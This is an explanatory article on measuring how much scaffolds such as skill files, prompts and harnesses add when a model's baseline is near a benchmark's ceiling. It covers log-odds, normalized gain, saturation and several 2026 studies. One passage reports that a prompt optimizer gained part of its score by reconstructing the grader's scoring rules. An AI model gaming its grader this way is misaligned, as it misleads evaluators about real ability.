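# Measuring what a scaffold adds when the model already scores near the top of the test

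## Scaffolds, baselines and saturated tests

A scaffold is anything people add around an AI model at run time to change how it works without changing the model itself. It can be a line of instructions, a search tool, a folder of written procedures, or the whole program that runs the model step by step. Scaffolds cost money and need upkeep, so the people who build or buy them want to know how much they improve results. They usually find out by running the model with and without the scaffold on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and comparing the scores. This works badly when the model alone solves nearly every task, because the score then has little room to rise.

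### Prompts, tools, skill files and harnesses

A prompt is text that the model receives along with the task, such as a request to show its working or a page of house style. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a web search or a command that writes a file. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 65 papers on skills for AI agents, describes a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions inside it. It reserves "skill" for a larger, reusable procedure with conditions for when it applies, steps to carry out, a rule for when to stop, and a name by which the model can call it. A skill may contain a prompt and may use several tools.

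A skill file stores such a procedure on disk. Anthropic introduced its skill format in October 2025 and made it an open standard two months later. The worked example in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) is a skill for PDF documents. Anthropic's model Claude could already interpret PDFs well but had little ability to manipulate them, for instance to fill in a form. The skill is a folder containing a main file, SKILL.md, two other files, reference.md and forms.md, and a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF.

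Skills load in stages. At the start of a session, the model's standing instructions contain only the name and description of each installed skill. When a user asks for help with a PDF form and a skill's description seems relevant, the model runs a command that reads SKILL.md into its context, the text it can draw on while working. SKILL.md refers to forms.md for form filling, so the model reads that file too before starting the task. It can run the script without reading the code. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, the name and description take about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the body of SKILL.md should stay under 5,000.

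A model may have a skill but never open it because the skill's description is too narrow. Comparing runs with and without the skill then measures the effect of about 100 extra tokens, not of the procedure. This fault seems to be common. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, which describes a tool for writing and testing skills, reports that the tool's suggestions improved triggering on five of the company's six public document skills.

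A harness is the program that runs the model in a loop. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines one as three procedures. The first selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees. The second carries out the model's actions and updates the state of the task. This includes passing calls to the right tool and checking outputs. The third decides when the attempt ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, is a harness by this definition.

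Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "scaffold" and "agent harness" as synonyms, but in the broader sense of "scaffold", an agent harness is one of several kinds. The guide also uses "evaluation harness" for the software that runs the test and grades the answers, which is part of the measuring equipment and not a scaffold.

### Comparing with and without

The standard way to evaluate a skill file, described in Agent Skills' *evaluating skills*, is to run each test case once with the skill and once without it, each time in a clean session. The score without the scaffold, here the skill, is the baseline. The gain is the score with the scaffold minus the baseline, normally given in percentage points. To test whether an edit improved an existing skill, evaluators use the older version as the baseline. NVIDIA's open-source tool SkillEvaluator likewise runs real tasks with and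 without each skill. Gains can be large when the tasks leave room for improvement. Jiang and colleagues cite an average gain of 16.2 points for human-curated skills on the SkillsBench benchmark.

Ranking models is a different exercise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write B(M, H) for the score of model M under harness H. To rank models, an evaluator fixes H and varies M. To value a scaffold, the evaluator fixes M and varies what surrounds it:

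gain = B(M, with scaffold) − B(M, without scaffold)

When both the model and the scaffold change from row to row, a leaderboard can't show the effect of either one alone. Zhang and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Pro under a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% under Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth models under SEAL.

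Some studies find smaller harness effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) kept the model fixed and found differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses. Only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero, although the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses and 16.8 points across twelve models. How much the harness matters relative to the model is therefore unsettled and probably depends on the tasks, but there is no dispute that measuring the effect of one requires holding the other fixed.

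Holding the model fixed takes more than using the same model name. *MedicalHarness* keeps constant the tasks and their environments, the exact model version, the serving software, the context window, the time limit and the set of random seeds. A test of a skill file also needs to keep the harness constant. Even with these controls, the result is specific to the pairing of harness and model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that swapping harnesses changed pass rates in particular pairings, but whether they rose or fell depended on the model. A five-point gain with one model is therefore weak evidence that another model would gain five points.

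### What saturation means

People often call a benchmark saturated when scores on it are very high. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires both that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores be approaching the highest level observed on the benchmark. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. A cluster of models at 40%, for example, might reflect a weakness that all current models share, noisy scoring, or faulty tasks, and a new kind of model could score higher.

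The study covers 60 text-only benchmarks. Most came from the evaluation sections of developers' reports between January 2022 and November 2025, and a benchmark from that source had to appear in at least five reports. Akhtar and colleagues took the scores of the top five models on each and computed a saturation index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, which measures how far two scores might differ by chance. When the gap between first and fifth is small compared with that error, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. The standard error is calculated with the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results.

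For example, the top five models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. With 500 problems, the standard error is 3.4 points, which gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high saturation (0.7 or more), and 14 of those showed very high saturation (0.9 or more). These labels depend heavily on the number of problems used in the formula. With all 500 problems instead of 22, the standard error for MATH-500 drops to about 0.7 points and the index to about 0.14, which is low on the study's scale. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice across all the benchmarks, the order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label. The study is therefore more reliable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for establishing that about half of them are saturated.

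Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, with the share rising from 42.9% of those less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that also included test size, answer format, language and several other properties, age and size had the most consistent effects. The size effect follows partly from the index's formula, since more tasks mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index. The age effect does not come from the formula, but it is still a correlation, based on 60 benchmarks and one snapshot of their leaderboards.

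The index also leaves out half of the definition because it measures only how tightly the top models cluster. It uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by construction. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, gets an index of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%. MATH-500 gets a lower index even though its leaders score 98% and 99%. Akhtar and colleagues discuss LiveBench as a case of stagnation, but the count of 29 does not separate such cases from benchmarks that models have nearly solved.

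A more basic problem with using the index to test a scaffold is that it compares models with each other, while the evaluator has only one model. The relevant quantity is headroom, the distance between that model's baseline and the highest score the test allows. A small model that scores 60% on MATH-500 has 40 points left to gain, even though the benchmark is useless for ranking the leading models. If the best model scores 99% on a benchmark and the fifth best scores 80%, the benchmark is good for ranking, but a scaffold around the best model can add at most one point. A company's private test may have no leaderboard, in which case nobody can compute the index for it.

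Anthropic's guide to evaluations comes closer to this need by defining saturation as the point where an agent has passed all the solvable tasks and has no room left to improve. The word "solvable" matters because a task with a faulty grader lowers the highest score any agent can reach. The guide warns that large improvements look small on a saturated test. Its example is the code review company Qodo, which was at first unimpressed by the model Opus 4.5 because its tests allowed only one attempt at each coding problem and missed the gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo built a new set of tests in response. This example involves a new model rather than a new scaffold, but a high baseline hides gains from either in the same way.

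### 96 without the skill file, 97 with it

Suppose that a team has written a skill file and tries it on 100 tasks, each of which the model either passes or fails. Without the file the model solves 96. With it, the model solves 97. The baseline is 96%, the gain is one percentage point, and the headroom was four points at most. (The case is invented, but nothing about it is unusual.)

A model that passes 96 of 100 tasks without a skill and 97 with it may still benefit from the skill on other work. The 96 tasks it already passes can only reveal harm, which is why the documentation for Agent Skills advises authors to remove or replace checks that pass both with and without the skill. All the evidence of benefit has to come from the other four tasks, and those may have faulty graders or need something the skill does not cover. A skill that doubled the model's success rate on longer and harder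 work could produce the same scores. Anthropic's post on skill-creator says that if the model begins to pass the tests without the skill, the skill's techniques may have become part of the model's default behavior, and the skill is "no longer necessary". This is sensible advice for work that resembles the 100 tasks, since nobody needs help with what the model already does, but it goes too far as a judgment of the skill.

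Anthropic distinguishes skills that let a model do something new from skills that record how a team prefers to do something the model can already do, such as reviewing a confidentiality agreement against set criteria. A test that checks only whether the final answer is right can miss the value of the second kind entirely, because it doesn't measure whether the model followed the team's process.

The opposite conclusion, that the skill helps, rests on a single task. A model's output varies between runs, so a task that passes on one run may fail on the next. If the model always solves 90 of the tasks and solves each of the other ten 60% of the time, it will average 96 with no scaffold. If the team runs that same setup twice, the second run will beat the first about 41% of the time. *What Does a Harness Buy?* says that anyone making a claim for a harness must show whether swapping the harness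 moves the score more than running the same one again. One run with each harness is not enough to show this.

A net gain of one task also doesn't show how many outcomes the skill file changed. The file may have fixed one of the four failures and broken nothing. It could also have fixed all four and broken three tasks that the model used to pass, changing the outcomes of seven tasks out of a hundred.

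## How a high baseline shrinks the visible gain

The skill file in the example raised the score from 96 to 97 out of 100 tasks. On a test where the model solved half the tasks, a one-point gain would be disappointing. At 96%, it is harder to judge, because even a scaffold that greatly improves the model's chances can add at most four points. The size of the gain also depends on the unit, and two scaffolds can rank differently under the usual units.

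### The same improvement at different baselines

Statisticians often compare improvements at different baselines in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 50% chance of success has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while a 96% chance has odds of 24 and log-odds of about 3.18. Log-odds have no upper limit, unlike percentages, which stop at 100.

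Suppose a scaffold adds one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds of success by about 2.72. If the baseline is 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 2.72, which is a success rate of 73%. If the baseline is 96%, the odds rise from 24 to 65, which is a success rate of about 98.5%. The visible gain is 23 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second, although the scaffold multiplied the odds by the same amount. It also removed a larger share of the failures at the higher baseline, cutting them by 62%, from 4 per hundred tasks to 1.5, compared with 46% at the lower baseline.

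| Baseline | Score after adding one unit of log-odds | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 | 15% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 46% |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 | 58% |
| 96% | 98.5% | 2.5 | 62% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 | 63% |

These figures treat all tasks as equally hard, which they rarely are. Suppose again that the model always solves 90 tasks and solves each of the other ten 60% of the time. One extra unit of log-odds lifts those ten from 60% to 80%, and the average score rises from 96 to 98.0 instead of 98.5. If the four failures came from faulty graders, the score would not move at all. The log-odds of a total score are therefore only a rough guide to changes on individual tasks. Item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task, handles this better. A real scaffold also may not shift the log-odds equally at every baseline, but assuming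 it does makes the ceiling's effect easier to see.

### Four ways to state a gain

Write b for the baseline and s for the score with the scaffold, both as fractions of 1. Evaluators can state the gain as:

- percentage points: 100 × (s − b)
- share of headroom closed: (s − b) / (1 − b)
- ratio of failure rates: (1 − s) / (1 − b), where lower is better
- change in log-odds: ln(s / (1 − s)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

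Suppose scaffold A raises the score on one test from 50% to 70%, and scaffold B raises the score on another from 90% to 95%.

| Measure | Skill file, 96% to 97% | Scaffold A, 50% to 70% | Scaffold B, 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Share of headroom closed | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Change in log-odds | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

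A gained far more in percentage points and slightly more in log-odds, but B closed a larger share of its headroom and removed a larger share of its failures. If B had reached 96%, its log-odds gain would have been 0.98, which is more than A's, and A would have led only in percentage points.

Such disagreements arise only when the baselines differ. If two scaffolds start from the same baseline on the same test, the one with the higher score ranks higher on all four measures. The share of headroom closed and the ratio of failure rates always agree when the highest possible score is 100%, because they then add up to 1. They can disagree when some tasks are impossible. If faulty graders cap the score at 98%, going from 96% to 97% closes half of the headroom but removes only a quarter of the recorded failures.

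Whether percentage points or failure rates are the better measure depends on how the model is used. A team that runs separate tasks and repairs each failure by hand avoids 20 repairs per hundred tasks with A and five with B, so percentage points measure the benefit well. Failure rates matter more when a job consists of many steps that must all succeed. If a job has 20 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 96% of the time finishes 44% of its jobs, and one that succeeds 98.5% of the time finishes 74%. A scaffold that adds 2.5 points on a test of single steps could therefore add 30 points on whole jobs.

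### Normalized gain

The share of headroom closed has a long history in physics teaching, where it goes by the name of normalized gain. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, used it to compare 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students in total. Students took a test of mechanics concepts before and after the course, and Hake computed for each course

g = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

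where "pre" and "post" are the class averages in percent. An evaluator of scaffolds puts the baseline in place of "pre" and the score with the scaffold in place of "post".

Hake wanted a measure that would allow fair comparisons between classes that started at different levels. Raw gains were unsuitable because classes with higher initial scores tended to gain fewer points (a correlation of −0.49). Normalized gain had almost no correlation with the initial score (+0.02), and it clearly separated the teaching methods, with traditional courses averaging 0.23 and courses with interactive methods 0.48. But the initial class averages in the survey ran from 18% to 71%, so it doesn't support using the measure at 96%.

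When the baseline is near 100%, the denominator is so small that chance can dominate the result. In the running example, g is 0.25. If the baseline run had happened to solve 94 tasks, g would have been 0.5, and if it had solved 98, g would have been −0.5. For the model with ten uncertain tasks, chance could easily produce either baseline. At a baseline of 100%, g is undefined because the denominator is zero. Normalized gain can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit, and a model that falls from 99% to 89% gets −10.

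These problems are worst when an evaluator computes g separately for many small tests and averages the results. In *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016) note that the average of individual gains is undefined if some students start with perfect scores, but the gain can still be calculated from the class averages. An evaluator with many small tests should likewise pool the scores before dividing. The guide also reports the criticism that normalized gain does not account for losses. A positive g, like any net gain, can therefore hide tasks that the model passed without the scaffold but failed with it.

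Normalized gain has a further fault that more data can't cure. If a scaffold multiplies the odds of success by k, then at baseline b

g = b(k − 1) / (1 + b(k − 1))

which rises with b toward a limit of 1 − 1/k. The last column of the first table shows this for k = 2.72, with g going from 0.15 at a baseline of 10% to 0.63 at 99%. Someone who compares a weak and a strong model by normalized gain would conclude that the scaffold did more for the strong one, even though it shifted the log-odds of both equally.

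Education researchers disagree about whether real data show such a bias. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, studied 4,551 students in 89 courses and concluded that normalized gain favors groups with high initial scores. They compared it with Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the spread of the scores instead of by the headroom. Coletta and Steinert replied with five examples that showed no such bias and attributed the finding to omitted variables. Hake's data fit poorly with a constant shift in log-odds. A shift of one unit would take g from 0.24 for a class starting at 18% to 0.55 for a class starting at 71%, but Hake saw no such trend. Classes that started higher may have been taught differently, but this is still a reason not to treat log-odds as the true scale and the others as distortions. Reporting both raw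 scores is safer, because readers can then compute whichever measure they need.

### Harm shows more easily than benefit

If a model scores 96%, a scaffold that lowers the log-odds by one unit reduces the score by 6.2 points, to 89.8%, while one that raises the log-odds by one unit adds 2.5 points. At a baseline of 50%, the two changes would be the same size.

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, found harm of this kind near a ceiling. They studied automatic prompt optimizers, which are programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt to raise its score, and examined which kinds of revision went with gains and losses. On two sets of arithmetic problems, the models started at an average of 97%, so no revision could add more than about three points on average. Yet revisions that inserted general directives such as "make sure to" or "do not" were associated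 with a change in accuracy 10.3 points worse than that of other revisions. The estimate adjusts for the state of the prompt before the revision, but it is observational, and most of the effect came from one of the two sets. Even so, it shows that a test can detect harm when scores have little room to rise.

A saturated test is still useful for checking whether a scaffold often harms work the model already does well, but it can easily miss harm that occurs only once in a thousand runs.

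### What a clean record says about rare misbehavior

Suppose that the team also watches for a serious fault, such as the model deleting a file that the user wanted to keep, and sees none in n runs. If the true chance of the fault is p per run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

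For small p, the logarithm of the left side is close to −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n runs without a fault, the 95% upper bound p on the fault's rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

A hundred clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. At that rate, a company that used the skill 10,000 times could lose 300 files. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs.

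Even this bound holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, and if the check catches every instance of the fault. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks give less information about new tasks than one attempt at each of a hundred tasks.

A scaffold can be harmful even when a comparison records no harm with or without it. If a scaffold raised the share of runs that delete files from one in 1,000 to one in 50, a team that made 100 runs with it and 100 without would still see no deletions in either set about 12% of the time.

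### Ceilings in tests of real skills

*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) introduces SkillAudit, a program that reads a skill and generates tests for it. The study covered 226 public skills from 23 occupational categories. For each skill, a language model wrote three scenarios meant to require something the skill provides and the model lacks. An agent attempted each scenario once with the skill and once without, and a second model graded both attempts against the same checklist. The gain is the share of checklist items passed with the skill minus the share passed without it.

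Many scenarios left no room for improvement. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, running in the Claude Code harness, passed every item without the skill in 23.9% of scenarios. For the stronger Sonnet 4.6 in the same harness, the share was 50.3%. In about half of the scenarios, the skill could therefore only leave Sonnet 4.6's score unchanged or lower it, even though the tests were supposed to target what the model could not do alone.

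The study reports baselines and gains for six combinations of harness and model. The last column below follows from those averages.

| Harness and model | Baseline | Gain in points | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1 | 63.0% | 24.8 | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 18.3 | 77% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 20.7 | 59% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9% | 16.4 | 82% |
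| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 71.8% | 18.5 | 66% |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 79.4% | 13.0 | 63% |

In all three harnesses, the skills added fewer percentage points to the score of the model with the higher baseline. Across the six combinations of model and harness, the correlation between baseline and gain was −0.90. Relative to headroom, the trend reversed in Codex and Claude Code, where the model with the higher baseline gained more, but not in OpenCode, where it gained slightly less.

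The pattern is even steeper within one combination, Codex with GPT-5.4. In the 93 scenarios where the baseline was below 50%, the average gain was 64.8 points. In the 384 where it was above 80%, the average gain was 3.4 points, and two-thirds of those scenarios did not change at all. Part of this contrast is due to chance, because each scenario had only one baseline run. Some scenarios in the low group scored unusually badly on that run and would tend to score higher on a second attempt even without the skill. Some in the high group scored unusually well and would tend to fall. Depending on the combination, between 3.8% and 10.9% of scenarios scored lower with the skill, but single runs cannot separate harm caused by the skill from ordinary variation.

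NVIDIA found a similar contrast between measures when it tested more than 300 of its own skills with SkillEvaluator, each in both Codex and Claude Code. In the results from August 2026, the average correctness score rose from 46 to 87 out of 100. The security score, which covers unsafe operations, leaked secrets and unauthorized access, rose from 97 to 98. NVIDIA scored security mainly to check that the skills did not make it worse, and a baseline of 97 suits that purpose.

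The skills closed 76% of the headroom in correctness and about a third in security, so the 41-to-1 ratio of point gains overstates how much more they helped correctness. The security figure is uncertain because the published scores are whole numbers, and rounding alone would allow anything from about 17% to 50%. NVIDIA ran 85% of the skills with one attempt per task and gives no confidence intervals, so we can't tell whether the one-point rise in security is more than noise. The 41-point rise in correctness is too large to plausibly be noise, but it was measured on specialized tasks built around NVIDIA's products, not on agents' work in general.

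### Why room to improve is not enough

Gong and Wen found almost no relationship between headroom and a scaffold's gain, although the SkillAudit results might suggest that an evaluator can predict one from the other. Across 2,095 prompt revisions on several models and benchmarks, the rank correlation between headroom and the change in accuracy was 0.047, where 1 would mean that more headroom always went with a larger gain.

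This is compatible with a ceiling effect, since a maximum score limits how far a score can rise but doesn't guarantee that it will. The two studies also measured different things. A single revision by an optimizer is a small change, and if most revisions achieve little, headroom can't predict much. SkillAudit compared results with a whole skill to results with no skill, on tasks derived from those same skills.

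Two tasks with nearly the same baseline can gain very different amounts from prompt optimization. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimization methods on four tasks with the model Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four tasks, 49% of the 72 optimization runs scored below the plain prompt. On HelpSteer2, the model scored 68.0 with a plain prompt, and the best method added 6.8 points. On WildBench, it scored 68.9, and the best method added 0.7. According to the paper, the gains differed because HelpSteer2 required ratings in a structured data format that the model could produce but did not use by default, whereas WildBench accepted the ordinary prose it already wrote. With a weaker model, Amazon's Nova Lite, only one of the six methods improved on the plain prompt for HelpSteer2, so the room for improvement depended on the model as well as the task.

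The paper proposes a cheap check for such opportunities: write 10 to 20 candidate prompts, try them on 20 questions, and optimize further only if the best one beats the plain prompt by more than two points. In the study this separated the one promising task from the other three. It is probably too lenient elsewhere, because the best of many candidates will often look good by luck. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for the gain to expect when no candidate is truly better:

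apparent gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

In the formula, k is the number of candidates, n is the number of questions, and σ is the standard deviation across questions of the difference between a candidate's score and the plain prompt's. The lowest σ measured in four optimization runs was 0.18. With that value, ten candidates and 20 questions, the formula gives almost nine points. The value would differ on other tasks, but a two-point threshold looks far too low for 20 questions.

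Giummarra and colleagues also define headroom as the distance to the best score that any change of text could achieve with the model, its settings and the scoring held fixed, a narrower definition than the distance to a perfect score. Nobody can observe that best score directly. Finding a better prompt shows that the headroom was at least as large as the resulting gain, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

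Their experiments show how much the two kinds of headroom can differ. They tested GEPA, an optimizer that rewrites prompts, and SkillOpt, one that edits a skill file. On HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining several passages, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 81.5% before optimization, leaving more than 18 points of visible headroom. GEPA's prompt made no measurable difference, and SkillOpt's skill file lowered the score by 6.2 points. The skill file included an instruction to add qualifiers, which could lead the model to answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" when the answer used for scoring was "8,211".

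On MATH-500, where the same model began at 85.2%, GEPA's prompt raised the score to 90.8%, closing about 38% of the visible headroom. The researchers read every answer whose score had changed and found that the new prompt had fixed 18 problems and broken four. In 12 of the 18, the model had previously reached its output limit before giving a final answer. In the other six, it had given a correct answer in a form the scoring program did not recognize. They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics. The gain is real for anyone who needs usable answers, but it is little evidence of better mathematical ability.

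In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) sort headroom by why the model fails. It may lack knowledge, run out of space for its answer, or misread the instructions or use the wrong format. They argue that better prompts help only with instruction and format failures. On a selection of very hard questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the model's baseline was about 10%, leaving 90 points of visible headroom. Six versions of the prompt, including optimized ones, each got two or three of 30 questions right. Samples that small could hide a modest benefit, but a further round with 100 questions also found no significant difference. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, all the optimization methods again left the score at the bottom of the scale.

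One of their results supports the warning about poor searches. On a financial analysis task with GPT-6, methods that changed a prompt's components one at a time found no gain, while GEPA, which rewrites the prompt freely, raised the score from 0.70 to 0.84. About a quarter of that increase came from a passage in which GEPA had reconstructed the grader's scoring rules.

These limits apply to prompts, and other scaffolds can fix failures that prompts can't. A search tool or a skill file can supply a missing fact, and a harness can let the model continue when its answer is cut short. For the team with the skill file, the causes of the four failures matter more than their number. If the failures came from a time limit or a faulty grader, the file could not have helped, and the same would be true at a baseline of 60% if the failures had the same causes.

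## Whether scaffolds matter less for stronger models

Many people expect scaffolds to lose their value as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, describes one reason this could happen: developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model itself, so the harness no longer has to supply them. The smaller gains of stronger models in SkillAudit seem to support this expectation, but a ceiling could also explain them. In Codex, GPT-5.4 gained fewer points than GPT-5.1, yet its shift in log-odds was larger, at about 1.7 against 1.4. Smaller gains on tasks where the stronger models still have plenty of room to improve would be better evidence.

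### Easy and hard questions on GAIA

Before collecting any data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered the hypothesis that scaffolds matter less for stronger models. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used the 53 questions at Level 1, the easiest level, and 86 harder ones at Level 2. Five models attempted every question three times with each of three scaffolds.

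ReAct is a plain loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. In planner-actor-rater, the model writes a plan, carries it out, and reviews the answer in a third role, where it can send the answer back for more work. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without access to tools, and a fresh session carries it out. The table leaves out attempts lost to a software fault. Each gap is the difference in points between the best and worst of the three scaffolds.

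| Model | ReAct, Level 2 | Planner-actor-rater, Level 2 | Planner-then-executor, Level 2 | Gap, Level 2 | Gap, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 4 |

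On the easy questions, the gaps between the best and worst scaffolds for Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 are no larger than chance would produce. Such a gap can't be negative, so even three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 to 6 points here, judging by the width of the published confidence intervals. The three models' highest scores were also nearly the same, between 83.6% and 84.9%, which may mean that the remaining questions have some problem that no scaffold can fix.

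The hypothesis that scaffolds matter less for stronger models failed on the harder questions. Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap between scaffolds in the study. In a regression that combined both levels and controlled for each question's difficulty, planner-actor-rater raised Opus's log-odds by 1.20 compared with ReAct, but GPT-5.5's by only about 0.20.

The 28-point figure depends on how lost attempts are counted. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models cut off 43 of Opus's 258 Level 2 attempts with planner-actor-rater, and none with ReAct. The gap is 28 points if those attempts are left out, 14 if they all count as failures, and 31 if they all count as successes. The fault tended to occur after a long session had discarded web addresses it had found earlier, so the lost attempts were probably harder than average, and the true gap is probably somewhat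 below 28. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level had missing attempts, all of them with Claude models. Counting lost attempts as failures also changes the ranking, giving Haiku and Gemini larger Level 2 gaps than Opus.

ReAct also had an interactive browser instead of the web search that the other two scaffolds had, and it had no text editor. The 28 points therefore combine the effect of planning and review with the effect of better tools. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, scores differed by 1.3 points for Opus, 3.5 for Sonnet, 4.3 for GPT-5.5, 10.9 for Gemini and 26.2 for Haiku. Apart from Gemini, these differences seem to fit the common belief that scaffolds matter less for stronger models much better than the headline result does.

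The result also depends on how the models are ranked. If they are ordered by their Level 2 scores with ReAct, as in the table, the better of the other two scaffolds added 19, 22, 28, 17 and 6 points, or 0.8, 1.0, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.4 in log-odds. The gain rises and then falls, and a ceiling does not fully explain the fall, because GPT-5.5 still had 24 points left to gain. However, these are only five models from three companies, and each company's models used its own search service, so differences in search quality may explain some of the variation.

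A ceiling can distort a comparison, as it did when Starace tested another hypothesis, that planning ahead would help most on questions with attached documents. Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered all ten such questions at Level 2 correctly with ReAct, so planning could raise their scores only on the other questions. For Gemini, the benefit of planning was 23 points lower on document questions than on others. Starace warns against reading this as evidence that planning hurts performance on document questions.

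Starace planned to run the models with extended reasoning but turned it off to control costs. A model that already plans before it acts may gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

### Software repair

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found a more regular decline in the benefit of harnesses for software repair. They collected public results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes reported problems in real code repositories. An agent needs some harness to edit files, so their baseline is mini-SWE-agent, a lightweight harness that offers little more than a command line. They compared it with SWE-agent, OpenHands and a harness listed only as "Tools".

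| Harness | Model | mini-SWE-agent | Richer harness | Gain in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 66.4% | 13.6 | 0.57 |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 70.4% | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 62.4% | 9.6 | 0.39 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 69.0% | 4.1 | 0.18 |
| Tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 0.43 |
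| Tools | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 0.35 |
| Tools | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 0.27 |

The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows that the ceiling explains only a small part of the drop in OpenHands' gain. If OpenHands had shifted Claude 4 Sonnet by the same 0.57 as the older model, the score would have been 76.6%, a gain of 11.7 points. Compression near the top of the scale therefore accounts for about two of the eight points by which the gain fell. A lower ceiling caused by faulty tasks doesn't fully explain the drop either. If the highest possible score were 80%, the shift would still have fallen from 0.92 to 0.53.

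The figures are weaker evidence than their regularity suggests. All three harnesses share the same baseline runs, so if mini-SWE-agent scored low by chance with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all three gains for that model are too high. With the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and treating the four OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent runs as independent, the drop from 0.57 to 0.25 is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but it needs per-task results and only totals are available here. The models also date from the first half of 2025, so the table covers a past step from one generation to the next and doesn't measure what a harness adds to a current model.

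Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiments with ten open-weight models, five from the Qwen family and five from DeepSeek. They compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a full product with its own tools for searching and editing, on 300 tasks from the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the oldest, R1, gained little from OpenCode and made only half as many tool calls in it as in mini-SWE-agent. The middle models gained more, but the newest, V4-Pro, scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent, a difference of two tasks.

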